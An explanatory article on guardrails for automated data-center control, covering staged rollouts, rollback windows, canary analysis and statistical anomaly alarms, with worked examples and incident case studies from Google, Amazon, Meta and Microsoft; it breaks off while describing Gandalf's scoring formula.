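# Guardrails for autonomous data-center operations: rollback windows and anomaly alarms

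## What an automated controller can damage, and what a guardrail does about it

A data center houses servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Websites, banks, phone apps and AI models depend on data centers. Over the past two decades, software has taken over much of the work of operating them from people. Programs now adjust the cooling, install new versions of services, redirect network traffic and restart machines that have stopped responding, often without a person approving each step.

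Here, a controller is any software that decides on and carries out changes to a data center. It can be a short script, a numerical optimiser, a policy learned from data, or an agent built on a large language model that reads alerts and chooses commands to run. A guardrail is a check or limit outside the controller's own judgement that prevents, stops or reverses a harmful action. It needs to be outside because a controller that has misread the state of the system will tend to misjudge the safety of its next action too. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on site reliability engineering (Google's name for the work of keeping services running), calls for infrastructure tools that cannot single-handedly take down production, the systems that serve real users, whoever or whatever uses them.

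### The facility and the computing layer

The facility layer supplies power and removes heat. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the cooling plant of a large commercial building, and many data centers use much the same equipment. Pumps push chilled water through coils, and fans blow warm room air across them. A chiller then cools the warmed water with a refrigeration cycle, and a cooling tower outside releases the heat by evaporation. Each piece of equipment works towards a set point, a target value such as the temperature of the water leaving the chiller.

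A controller on this layer mostly changes set points and switches equipment on and off. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reviews predictive controllers that adjust water temperatures and flow rates and choose which machines run. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators of very large data centers have also used learned models to tune cooling set points. On the power side, pumps can automatically switch to battery power and chillers can automatically restart on generators when the utility supply fails, according to *why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, an article from the engineering consultancy Cundall.

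The computing layer consists of the servers, the networks between them, their configuration and the services that customers see. In a history of its automation, Google says the jobs it has automated include rolling out new software versions, changing the configuration of running systems and preparing whole clusters of machines. TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* adds everyday tasks, such as restarting a service or giving it more capacity when demand rises.

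Two such actions can each be a one-line edit in a configuration file yet have very different effects. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts attaching an extra disk to a virtual machine, which happens while the machine runs, with changing its pricing type from "standard" to "spot", which destroys the machine and creates a new one.

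The layers also respond at different speeds. In the plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, a new water flow rate took effect within about five minutes, while the order in which chillers took turns could change only every few weeks. A bad configuration can reach thousands of servers in seconds. The layers also affect each other, since moving computing work from one hall to another moves the heat as well.

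### The control loop and the places for a guardrail

A controller measures, decides, acts and verifies in a loop. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop of today's language-model agents back to autonomic computing, an older programme for self-managing systems with the steps monitor, analyze, plan and execute.

The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues is an example of this loop. Every five minutes it read about 50 sensor values and generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 settings. It discarded those that a neural network predicted would break a temperature or flow constraint, then usually picked the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, all within a minute. The building management system ran its own safety checks on the chosen settings and could modify them before they reached the equipment. The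 next sensor readings showed the effect of the settings applied.

By the definition above, only the building management system's check is a guardrail in this design. The neural network's filter is part of the controller and fails whenever the network's predictions are wrong.

Guardrails applied before an action include fixed limits on values, checks that the preconditions hold, human approval, and dry runs, which compute and show what an action would change without changing anything. Another is an estimate of the blast radius, the share of machines, services or customers that one action can harm. The network-repair system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) makes this estimate from the network map. It identifies the services and customers that would suffer if the action went wrong, verifies that spare capacity can absorb the loss of the device, and looks for other work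 in progress that would make the harm worse. Above a set threshold, it blocks the action and calls a person. A controller's autonomy level is how much it may do without such a call.

*During* the action, the main tools are staging and speed limits. A canary is a small part of the system that receives a change first, so operators can compare it with the rest. Bake time is the wait between rollout stages that gives defects time to show. Staging matters even for a correct change because, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out, a change can be right in its final state and unsafe on the way there. Replacing one network route with another is harmless once finished, but if the old route disappears before the new one works, traffic has nowhere to go until then.

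A circuit breaker halts a controller when it acts too fast, too broadly or with too many failures. Google had a simple one in its early cluster scripts, which paired every test with an automatic fix. If a fix failed several times, the automation stopped and notified someone. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the term more narrowly in its Elastic Container Service (ECS), which runs customers' packaged programs. The ECS circuit breaker checks whether newly started tasks become healthy within a set time, according to AWS's *Accelerate software delivery with Amazon ECS*.

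The anomaly alarm and the rollback come *after* the action. The alarm is a signal raised when measurements depart from what operators expect, and the rollback is a return to the state or version before the change. Both depend on the verify step, which is easy to do badly. A tool's success message confirms only that the tool accepted the command, and Zhao and colleagues warn that this does not show the service has recovered. Google's AI Operator, the incident-handling agent in Papapanagiotou and colleagues' paper, therefore waits a fixed period after each repair and checks whether the original alert has cleared.

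### Why automation changes the problem

People also make mistakes in data centers, especially when they are tired. Google prefers automation partly because a person who performs the same procedure hundreds of times will not do it the same way each time. Software will, and a bug in it can be fixed everywhere at once. But until someone fixes the bug, the software repeats the same mistake wherever it runs, and faster than a person could.

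Engineers at Google set up a large Bigtable database so that it left the first of twelve disks in each machine unused. A year later, a separate piece of automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to wipe, so it wiped the whole database, several petabytes, at once. The data survived because there were copies elsewhere. A technician applying the same mistaken rule one machine at a time would have wiped one server, perhaps ten, before somebody complained.

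Slowing every action to human speed is a poor safeguard because it also slows repairs. When Google moved its advertising databases onto shared machines, switching to a standby database by hand took 30 to 90 minutes. The program that replaced this procedure finished in under 30 seconds in 95% of cases.

A less obvious risk is that as software takes over routine work, operators lose the practice they need when it fails. Google's history recommends regular drills for that reason. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, however, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot scale, and want engineers to design guardrails instead. If they are right, the guardrails have to work in the cases where a practised operator would once have stepped in.

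### A simple model of the damage

How much harm a bad change does depends on a few quantities, and it helps to write them down:

harm = spread rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to reverse) + irreversible harm

These factors are standard in reliability engineering. Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, estimates the cost of a failure from the time to detect it, the time to repair it, the share of users it affects and how often it happens. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, plots the fall in user happiness during an incident and observes that a gentler slope helps, as faster detection does. That slope corresponds to the spread rate.

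In a hypothetical case, a faulty configuration spreads to 100 servers a minute. The alarm fires after 10 minutes, the decision to reverse takes another 2, and the reversal takes 8. We pessimistically assume that the fault keeps spreading until the reversal is complete, and that all affected servers then recover at once. The table compares two improvements by the number of servers reached and the server-minutes of faulty operation.

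| Case | Servers per minute | Total minutes | Servers reached | Server-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Detection time halved | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 11,250 |
| Spread rate halved | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Spread rate halved, but the alarm needs 1,000 faulty servers | 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 22,500 |

Halving the spread rate reduces the number of servers reached more than faster detection does, because it halves the whole product, while faster detection shortens only one of the three times. The two are close in server-minutes. In the last row, the alarm fires only once 1,000 servers are faulty, so a slower rollout also delays the alarm, and the total of faulty operation ends up higher than in the starting case. A slow rollout therefore needs an alarm sensitive enough to detect faults in a small group of servers.

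In the model, the size of the system limits how far a change can spread. If a change reaches every server in the first few seconds, before any alarm can fire, only the three times matter. Those times never fall to zero. Sachto gives the example of an alarm based on logs that take five minutes to arrive, which adds five minutes to every detection. Even an automatic switch to another region takes time to have an effect.

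A controller that raises the supply air temperature to save energy also shortens the time people or guardrails have to respond to a cooling failure. Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures* reports a study by Kishor Khankari in which cabinets drawing 2.5 kilowatts lasted 3 minutes 15 seconds after cooling stopped if the supply air had been at 65°F (18°C), and 1 minute 15 seconds if it had been at 75°F (24°C).

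The last term, irreversible harm, is hard to measure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) scores each type of action from 0 to 1 by how easily one can undo it: 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.30 for a traffic shift, and 0.10 for a restart. The method combines this score with the action's estimated blast radius and refers the action to a person if the result falls below a threshold. At the default threshold, a restart runs automatically only if its blast radius is less than about 44% of the largest among the candidate actions.

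The idea is sound, but the numbers come from 30 hand-labelled recovery traces. Blast radius is also measured relative to the other available actions, so the least dangerous action can pass even when all of them are dangerous. A low score does not mean that an action is harmful, either. A restart cannot be undone, yet restarting services is among the most routine things automation does.

### Rollback windows and what they return to

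A rollback window is the period after a change in which software monitors the effects and automatically reverses the change if an alarm fires. The definition involves both how long the software monitors the change and how long the earlier state can still be restored.

Amazon ECS has separate settings for monitoring a partial rollout and for keeping the old version available. AWS's *Amazon ECS canary deployments* defines the "canary bake time" as how long the service monitors the small first group before it continues, and the "deployment bake time" as how long the old version keeps running after all traffic has moved to the new one. Rollback is easy until the deployment bake time ends, but AWS warns that running both versions may double resource use in the meantime. In the service's blue/green mode, all the traffic moves at once, according to AWS's *Amazon ECS blue/green service deployments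 workflow*. That mode therefore doesn't limit how fast damage spreads and relies on a fast reversal.

Rolling back is harder when a defect appears after the old version has shut down. Zhao and colleagues describe a payment service whose new release never clears its cache. Memory fills up, calls slow down, and customers' retries add load. Suppose the problem becomes visible after six hours, but the old version shut down after one. The alarm still fires, but operators have to redeploy the old version while the service is failing. Restarting the servers would stop the alarm temporarily but wouldn't fix the defect.

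A rollback restores a known-good state, which is a saved configuration that has worked before. ECS keeps each version's settings fixed, so a rollback brings back exactly the environment that ran previously (InfoQ, 2025). That environment may no longer work as well if conditions around it have changed. Sachto recommends rolling back because it usually helps users much faster than writing a corrected version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues are more wary because, when dozens of changes follow each other quickly, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches that arrived in between. They would rather switch off only the faulty feature or have AI write a targeted fix. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends mostly on how much else has changed since the saved state.

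Operators can restore a cooling plant's earlier set point in a moment, but they can't restore its earlier state as quickly, because the water takes time to respond. The usual protection is a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted, and takes over when the main one is switched off or breaks a limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in the buildings Luo and colleagues studied, the learned system handed control back to the existing rule-based program when no safe action remained. The handover has to come early enough for the fallback controller to work. Cundall reports that after a failure in Sydney, the returning water had become so hot that the chillers were difficult to restart. A fallback controller that takes over a plant in that condition may have no good action left.

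## Staged releases and the timed rollback, from the 2010s

The rollback window comes from software releases, which have long been a leading cause of outages. Roth (2015) attributed most outages of Google's services to deploying a change. Releasing less often doesn't solve this. Google's *Canarying Releases* argues that frequent releases are smaller, and that small releases take less effort to roll back. A slow release process also delays fixes for known flaws. Large operators therefore kept releasing quickly and limited how many customers a new version could reach before there was evidence that it worked.

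Staging also preserves the benefit of spare equipment. In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Brooker (2022) considers a machine that is down for one month a year, and so is available about 92% of the time. Two such machines, either of which can carry the load, are available 99.3% of the time if they fail independently, but only 92% if they fail together. Installing the same faulty release on both at once is a common cause of their failing together.

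The navigation company Waze estimated that canary releases could prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. This is a user's own estimate, published on a vendor's blog. Even if it is accurate, Waze would need other defences against the remaining three quarters.

### Amazon's pipeline, step by step

Amazon's developers used to spend hours or days managing deployments by hand. The company then built pipelines that test changes and deploy them to production automatically. One pilot team cut the time from checking in code to running it in production by 90%, according to AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery*.

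AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020) announced AWS engineer Clare Liguori's detailed account of the mature system, and AWS (2021) later sent the full text to NIST, the US standards institute. Nobody watches most deployments in this system. After a team member reviews the code, the pipeline automatically advances the change or rolls it back. Configuration changes and operating system patches go through the same kind of pipeline.

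The change first passes through several test environments. The last has the same alarms as production, and there the new version runs beside the old one on a single machine to test whether the two can work together. The change then goes to production, which Amazon divides into regions. Each region is divided into Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centers. In 2020 there were 24 regions and 76 zones, and deploying to them one at a time could have taken weeks. Amazon's teams therefore group the regions into waves of increasing size. The table shows a typical arrangement.

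| Stage | Where the new version goes | Minimum bake time afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One-box stage, at the start of every wave | One machine or container, usually with at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One region with few requests, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One region with many requests, one zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
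| Wave 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| Wave 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

A release goes first to a quiet region, to limit the harm if it is bad, and then to a busy one, so that customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Within a region, the pipeline typically replaces at most a third of the machines at a time. Some teams deploy in steps of 5% but roll back in steps of 33%.

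The minimum bake times in the table add up to between 25 and 33 hours, but a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. The pipeline also waits between zones and starts no deployments at night, on weekends or on holidays. Many teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons. They avoid these times because an automatic rollback sometimes needs a person to finish the recovery, and on-call engineers respond more slowly outside working hours.

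During each wait, the pipeline monitors one combined alarm for the team. It fires if any of the team's services has too many errors, slow responses or exhausted resources, or if Amazon's continuous test requests start to fail. Every deployment the team has in progress in that region then rolls back to the previous package. The one-box stage has an extra alarm for the single machine, because that machine's errors can disappear in the regional average. In Google's example, a canary that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%.

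A wait without such an alarm is much less effective. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a 60-minute pause between regions, during which engineers could halt a release if they noticed a problem. Many bad releases still reached the third region.

Connecting the alarm directly to the rollback can also save a lot of time. In May 2025 a configuration change disrupted Google's virtual machine service. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), monitoring alerted engineers after 45 minutes. They spent another 6 hours and 21 minutes diagnosing the problem before they began the rollback, which took 26 minutes. An automatic rollback at the first alert would have prevented most of the outage, if the alarm could have been linked to the change.

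### How long the window has to be

A release can bake for a week without revealing anything if nobody uses it. Brooker therefore considers counting requests the obvious alternative to counting hours, but notes that this is also a problem because customers do different things at different times. Amazon's pipelines wait for both a minimum time and a minimum number of data points, such as 100 requests to a particular function.

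How many requests are enough depends on the size of the defect. Suppose a service normally fails on 0.1% of requests, and a faulty release doubles that to 0.2%. The operator sends *n* requests to the new version and *n* to the old one, then compares the two error rates. If the release really is faulty, chance makes the measured difference vary with a standard error of

√[(0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / n] = √(0.002995 / n)

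The operator wants a harmless release to cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time, so the alarm fires only when the new version's error rate is higher by more than 1.645 standard errors. The operator also wants to catch a real doubling 80% of the time. For that, the true difference of 0.001 has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the alarm line. Using the same standard error for both conditions, a common simplification, gives

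n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.002995 / 0.001² ≈ 18,500 requests per group

At that size, the old version produces about 18 errors and the new one about 37. The next table applies the same formula to larger and smaller defects, for a busy service that receives 1,000 requests a second in the region and a quiet one that receives 10. In both cases, the canary gets a tenth of the requests.

| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests per group | Busy service | Quiet service |
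|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 830 | 8 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 0.2% | 18,500 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.3 million | 3.6 hours | 15 days |

Amazon's one-hour stage is therefore more than long enough for the busy service but short for the quiet one, whose 3,600 canary requests in an hour are only enough to detect a rise to roughly 0.4%. The 12-hour wait after the first wave partly compensates, because the whole region then runs the new version and even the quiet service handles 432,000 requests. But no part of the region still runs the old version for comparison, and Google warns that before-and-after comparisons are risky because time is one of the largest causes of variation.

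The figure of 18,500 falls to about 13,000 canary requests if the canary is compared with all of the remaining 90% of traffic. A stricter false-alarm limit of 1% raises the original figure to about 30,000 per group. Operators may well want the stricter limit, because five independent tests at 5% each would stop a harmless release 23% of the time. The formula assumes that requests are independent, but Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, point out that one user's actions are related and that ignoring this produces too many false alarms. The formula also assumes a single check at the end. An alarm that checks continuously needs a different kind of test, such as the one for error counts by Lindon and Malek in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*.

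A minimum of 100 requests is very small compared with these numbers. If a new version fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 requests, and even then a single failure would rarely set off an alarm. Amazon requires the minimum in addition to the hours of waiting, to make it likely that the new code has run at all.

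Some canaries need to run for a minimum time, however much traffic they receive. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night can miss them. For software that processes long jobs, such as video encoding, Google recommends a canary that lasts at least as long as one job. The release schedule limits how long a canary can run, because a team that releases 20 times a day can't give each version a separate day-long canary.

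### Defects that appear after the window

The payment service that filled its memory by never clearing its cache had a memory leak. Suppose a server has 8 gigabytes free and a new release leaks 100 megabytes an hour. The leak has used about 1% of the free memory after the one-box stage, and about 16% after a further 12 hours. An alarm set for nearly full memory would not go off at either point. The server runs out of memory after 80 hours, by which time the release may be in many regions.

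Frequent releases can hide a memory leak, because each deployment restarts the program and empties its memory. The program then fails during a holiday, when releases stop. An alarm on steady growth in memory use could detect the leak during the first wave of a release.

A certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity, stops being valid on a fixed date. If a release installs a 90-day certificate and nobody arranges its renewal, everything works for 90 days and then fails at the same moment wherever that certificate is in use. Staging the installation does not prevent this, because the expiry date is written in the file. Rolling back may only restore an older certificate that has already expired. The useful guardrail here is a daily check of how many days remain before expiry.

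A staged release can also miss a defect that only a particular input triggers. On May 29, 2025, Google released new code in Service Control, a system that checks customers' requests against quotas and other policies. The release went region by region and raised no alarm because the faulty part never ran, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields. The new code couldn't handle them, and Service Control crashed around the world. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compares such code to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout.

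No practical bake time would have helped, nor would more ordinary requests. But the policy was also a change, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, without any stages. Google has since said that such data must spread gradually, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has moved towards staged releases for its configuration. Hochstein asks what new failures might follow when regions temporarily hold different quota data. That is a real drawback, but it seems less serious than a worldwide crash.

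### What makes a change reversible

Automatic rollback depends on the old version still working when it is restored. Nobody checks this when the alarm fires, so engineers have to make sure of it beforehand. Amazon's sample checklist for code reviewers includes a question about this.

The most common obstacle to rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read them. Much smaller changes can also cause trouble. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. If a release changes the interval to ten seconds, servers still running the old version will close their connections to updated ones, both during the release and during any rollback.

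Amazon's solution is to split such a change into two releases. In AWS's example, a service stores its data in a format called XML and wants to move to another called JSON:

1. Version 1 reads and writes XML.
2. Version 2, the "Prepare" release, can read both formats but still writes XML. Going back to version 1 is safe because no JSON exists yet.
3. Version 3, the "Activate" release, writes JSON. Going back to version 2 is safe because version 2 can read both.

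Going back from version 3 to version 1 is *not* safe. Suppose version 3 has been running for a day when engineers find that version 2 introduced a bug that makes some pages slow. Version 1 ran well and is the last version without the bug, but if they restore it, the service can't read anything that customers saved during the past day.

For this reason Amazon usually waits a few days between the two releases, until it is confident that it won't need version 1 again. Engineers also confirm that every server has received the Prepare release, because deployment tools can report success when only a minimum number of servers is healthy, and a server that missed the Prepare release would fail in the second release.

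Even when data formats are compatible, rollback can't repair records that a faulty version has already deleted or corrupted. It replaces only the program, so the old version will run correctly on damaged data. Brooker adds that this applies to caches and queued requests as well as to databases. Engineers can restore a copy saved before the change, but if they made the copy at nine o'clock and restore it at eleven, they lose two hours of customers' work unless they can replay it from a separate log.

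Engineers can test whether a release can be rolled back. At AWS, they install the new version on about half of a test system, then on all of it, and then roll it back in the same steps while realistic traffic continues. In one case, though, each service had only one test server, so the old and new versions never ran side by side, and a defect that appeared only when both were running reached production. The team behind Amazon's DynamoDB database also deliberately rolls software back before each deployment. The state after a rollback may differ from the state before the release, according to a passage from the team's paper quoted by Willison (2022).

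### Google's 2026 argument against waiting and rolling back

This method assumes that changes arrive slowly enough to watch, and Google's reliability engineers doubt that this will last. Software organisations now aim to use AI to produce up to four times as many code changes, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fixed bake times and ordinary canaries to become bottlenecks.

Suppose one stage holds each release for 12 hours, so two releases a day can pass through it. A team that makes 10 changes a day puts 5 into each release. At 40 changes a day, each release contains 20. If every change has a 1% chance of being faulty, the share of releases with at least one fault rises from 5% to 18%, and rolling back one bad change in the larger release also removes 19 others. Amazon's pipeline reduces the bundling by letting the next release start as soon as the first step is free. But if a change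 takes four or five business days to reach everyone, a team making 40 changes a day has 160 to 200 changes on the way at any time.

The second part of the argument is that a rollback may also remove later security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change). The severity depends on when the alarm fires. If it fires an hour into the one-box stage, rolling back loses only the current release, because the machine was running the previous version an hour earlier. If the defect appears three days later, 120 changes may have followed it. The argument is therefore strong against late rollbacks but fairly weak against rollbacks inside the window.

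More ordinary measures also reduce the problem. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* warns against sending application, infrastructure and configuration changes through a single pipeline, because one failure then forces the team to revert them all. AWS also recommends being able to compare the current release with the rollback target, including their library versions, which would show engineers which fixes a rollback would remove.

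Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose three other methods. One is wider use of feature flags, which are settings that switch code on or off while the program runs. According to AWS's *Implement change*, operators can use them to turn off a faulty feature without rolling back. The other changes stay in place, and the switch can take effect quickly.

Google's own outages show the limits of flags. A flag helps only if someone has already put it around the code that fails, and few teams put one around a library upgrade, which can introduce a memory leak. Google said a flag would have caught the June 2025 defect in staging, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Hochstein doubts this because the fault went unnoticed in production for two weeks. He seems to be right, since switching the code on gradually would not have exposed the fault until a policy with blank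 fields turned up.

The code did have an emergency off switch. Cyber Security News reports that engineers were using it within 40 minutes and most regions recovered within two hours, although one large region took longer because its restarting servers overloaded a database. Changing a flag can also cause an outage. The May 2025 outage began when a configuration change disabled a flag by mistake, and the checks that should have made the change gradual did not run.

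Another proposal is the adaptive rollout, which replaces fixed waits with a decision based on the evidence so far. Zhao, Liu and Deb described such a system at Uber in 2019. In their example, a feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with a comparison group of equal size in the first four stages. The simplest schedule moves to the next stage after a set time. A second is designed to collect enough data to detect a chosen amount of harm, and a third adjusts the rollout's speed and scope based on the signals so far and the risk the operator will accept.

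For a busy service, this could remove most of the delay. By the earlier calculation, the one-box stage could end after about 3 minutes instead of an hour. For the quiet service, the same rule would extend the wait to 5 hours, because any test has to wait for enough requests to arrive. Some faults also take time to appear however fast the test is, such as a slow memory leak or a failure that occurs only at the midday peak.

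Operators can send the new version artificial requests or copies of real ones, but Google warns that both are risky. Artificial requests to a billing system might charge real customers, and copied requests can distort a cache that both versions share. An adaptive rollout therefore still needs a minimum duration to catch defects that depend on elapsed time.

The last proposal is the forward fix, a new version that repairs the defect, in this case written and deployed by AI. Sachto objects to patching during an outage because users suffer for longer, an objection that also appears in *Canarying Releases*. AI weakens that objection by writing the patch faster, but a person or an AI still has to find the cause first, whereas a rollback needs only good evidence that the latest release is to blame. The patch is also new code, while the old version has already run in production. Sending the patch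 through a normal one-box stage makes it at least an hour slower than a rollback, and skipping the stages deploys the least tested code in the system everywhere at once.

Amazon's rule for urgent changes is a sensible model for AI-written fixes. An urgent change goes through all the usual steps with shorter waits, very experienced engineers review it, other changes stay out of the pipeline as far as possible, and people watch the deployment. This takes too much attention to do routinely when a team makes 40 changes a day, which is a reason to keep rolling back first and fixing the defect afterwards.

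Google still rolls back faulty changes. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that supports all its Gemini models, and customers began to see errors. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. They identified the change, restored the previous configuration and added capacity. The service had fully recovered 1 hour and 58 minutes after the errors began.

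A forward fix is better than a rollback when the old version can't read the current data, when it has a security flaw that attackers know about, or when the rest of the system has changed so much that nobody has tested the old version with it. Engineers can also rebuild the old version with the missing security patches. Like a forward fix, that build has never run in production, so it needs its own canary.

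## Alarms that stop or reverse a change, from the 2010s

Automatic rollback needs a rule that turns measurements into a decision while a release is still under way. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers write such rules. Each rule has a query, which fetches a measurement such as the error rate for the servers that have received the change, and a threshold, which turns the measurement into a pass or a fail. Each rule also lists the rollout stages where it applies, because a rule that works for a whole region may be useless for a canary with little traffic. If a check fails, most of Meta's release pipelines go back to the previous version, and some pause and call an engineer.

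### Fixed limits, control groups and running sums

The simplest threshold is a fixed limit. A team might fail a release if its servers use more than 90% of their processors' capacity, or if more than 1% of requests end in an error. A fixed limit catches crashes and large jumps in errors almost at once, but it misses smaller changes. A release that raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.8% still passes, despite the eightfold increase. A lower limit would catch more of these changes, but if it is too low, ordinary traffic peaks will cross it.

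Engineers can also set the limit statistically, for example at three standard deviations either side of the usual average. A healthy measurement then causes a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. With one reading a minute, a team would get a false alarm about every six hours from one measurement, or about every four minutes from 100 unrelated measurements.

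Comparing the canary with a control group, which still runs the old version, removes much of this problem. A traffic peak raises both groups' response times, so the difference between them stays small. The comparison can miss a fault that harms both groups. If the new version overloads a database that the old version also uses, both slow down and the comparison shows little difference. A fixed limit on the database itself would catch that fault.

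Small, lasting changes call for a method that adds up evidence. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this with one line of arithmetic:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (x_t − μ)/σ − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, μ is the usual average and σ is the usual standard deviation. The allowance k makes the sum S shrink back towards zero when nothing is wrong. The alarm fires when S exceeds the threshold h. Suppose a service's response time usually averages 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and the team sets k = 0.5 and h = 5. A release makes the service slightly slower from the second minute on.

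| Minute | Response time (ms) | Added to the sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 113 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 104 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 115 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 111 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 117 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 106 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 119 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

The alarm fires in minute 9, although no single reading comes near the three-deviation limit of 130. In general, if the average rises by one standard deviation, the sum grows by about 0.5 a minute and crosses the line after roughly ten minutes. The fixed limit would take 44 minutes on average. But the fixed limit nearly always catches a sudden jump of five standard deviations on the first reading, while the CUSUM usually needs a second, so it makes sense to run both.

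SAS, which makes statistical software, describes choosing h and k to keep false alarms far apart and detect real shifts quickly. Operators can also start the sum above zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier showing that this head start speeds up the response to an early fault and has little effect on a healthy process. A head start suits software releases because the operator knows when the risk begins. If the sum started at 2.5, the alarm in the table would fire in minute 7.

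However, a CUSUM needs an accurate baseline. If response times rise every afternoon but the baseline stays fixed, the sum rises too, and the alarm fires on a healthy service. Using the difference between the canary and the control group as x_t avoids most of these false alarms.

### Canary analysis at Google and Netflix

By 2018 Google had put the comparison into one central service, which evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how it worked. A release tool installed the change on part of a system, then sent the service a list of the machines that had it and the machines to use as the control group. The service collected at least five minutes of data, ran its checks and returned PASS, FAIL or, if the result was inconclusive, NONE. A single failed check produced a FAIL. The release tool then continued the release, rolled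 it back or alerted a person.

A request could include several comparisons. A new front end can break the back end behind it, so the service could also compare the back ends that received the canary's traffic with those that didn't.

The service also ignored a check's failure as normal if that check had often failed in similar past releases. This spared teams a lot of tuning, but engineers who kept retrying a dangerous release could eventually get it through. Some engineers disregarded a failure and released a broken version. Relative comparisons also worked badly near zero, since few teams care if errors triple from one to three in a million requests.

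Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a formal review. Teams that didn't use it had more of these reviews, though they may have differed in other ways. Davidovič and Beyer found the benefit very hard to measure properly because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been.

Netflix had its own system. Slides from QCon New York (2015) show a service with 88 servers on the old version, 6 on the new one (the canary), and 6 more on the old one as a control group. Google and Netflix released an open-source successor, Kayenta, in 2018. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips recommend starting the control servers at the same time as the canary. A server that has run for weeks may have a full cache, so comparing it with a newly started one would mix up the effects of the restart and the new code.

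Kayenta plugs into Spinnaker, a tool for managing releases. By default, it evaluates each metric with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the readings from both groups to check whether one group's tend to be higher. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, a metric fails only if the test shows a difference with 98% confidence and the difference exceeds the team's limit. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% against a limit of 20%, but the metric passes because the data are too noisy.

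Kayenta then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. The release continues if the score is high, can be referred to a person if it is middling, and is rolled back if it is low. With ten equally weighted metrics and a pass mark of 80, two metrics can fail without stopping the release. This tolerates noise better than Google's rule did, but averaging can hide a serious fault. Teams can therefore mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the score to zero.

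### How Gandalf finds the responsible rollout

Google's service and Kayenta each evaluate a known change. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, it was often hard to identify which change had caused a problem. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, report more than 300 rollouts a day, with about 45% of clusters receiving more than one. When machines started to crash, any of several updates could be responsible.

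Gandalf first groups similar error messages into types of fault. From the previous 30 days it forecasts how often each type should occur in the next hour, and it flags a count more than four standard deviations away from the forecast. Then it looks for the cause. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component updated there beforehand. It counts as a veto, in the component's favour, if the update came afterwards, since an update can't have caused an earlier fault. The score for each component is

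score = Σ w_i × ln[(P_i − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

P_i is the number of votes in window i, where the four windows are the first 1, 24 and 72 hours after the update and the whole period since. Their weights w_i are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after an update count most. B is the number of vetoes.

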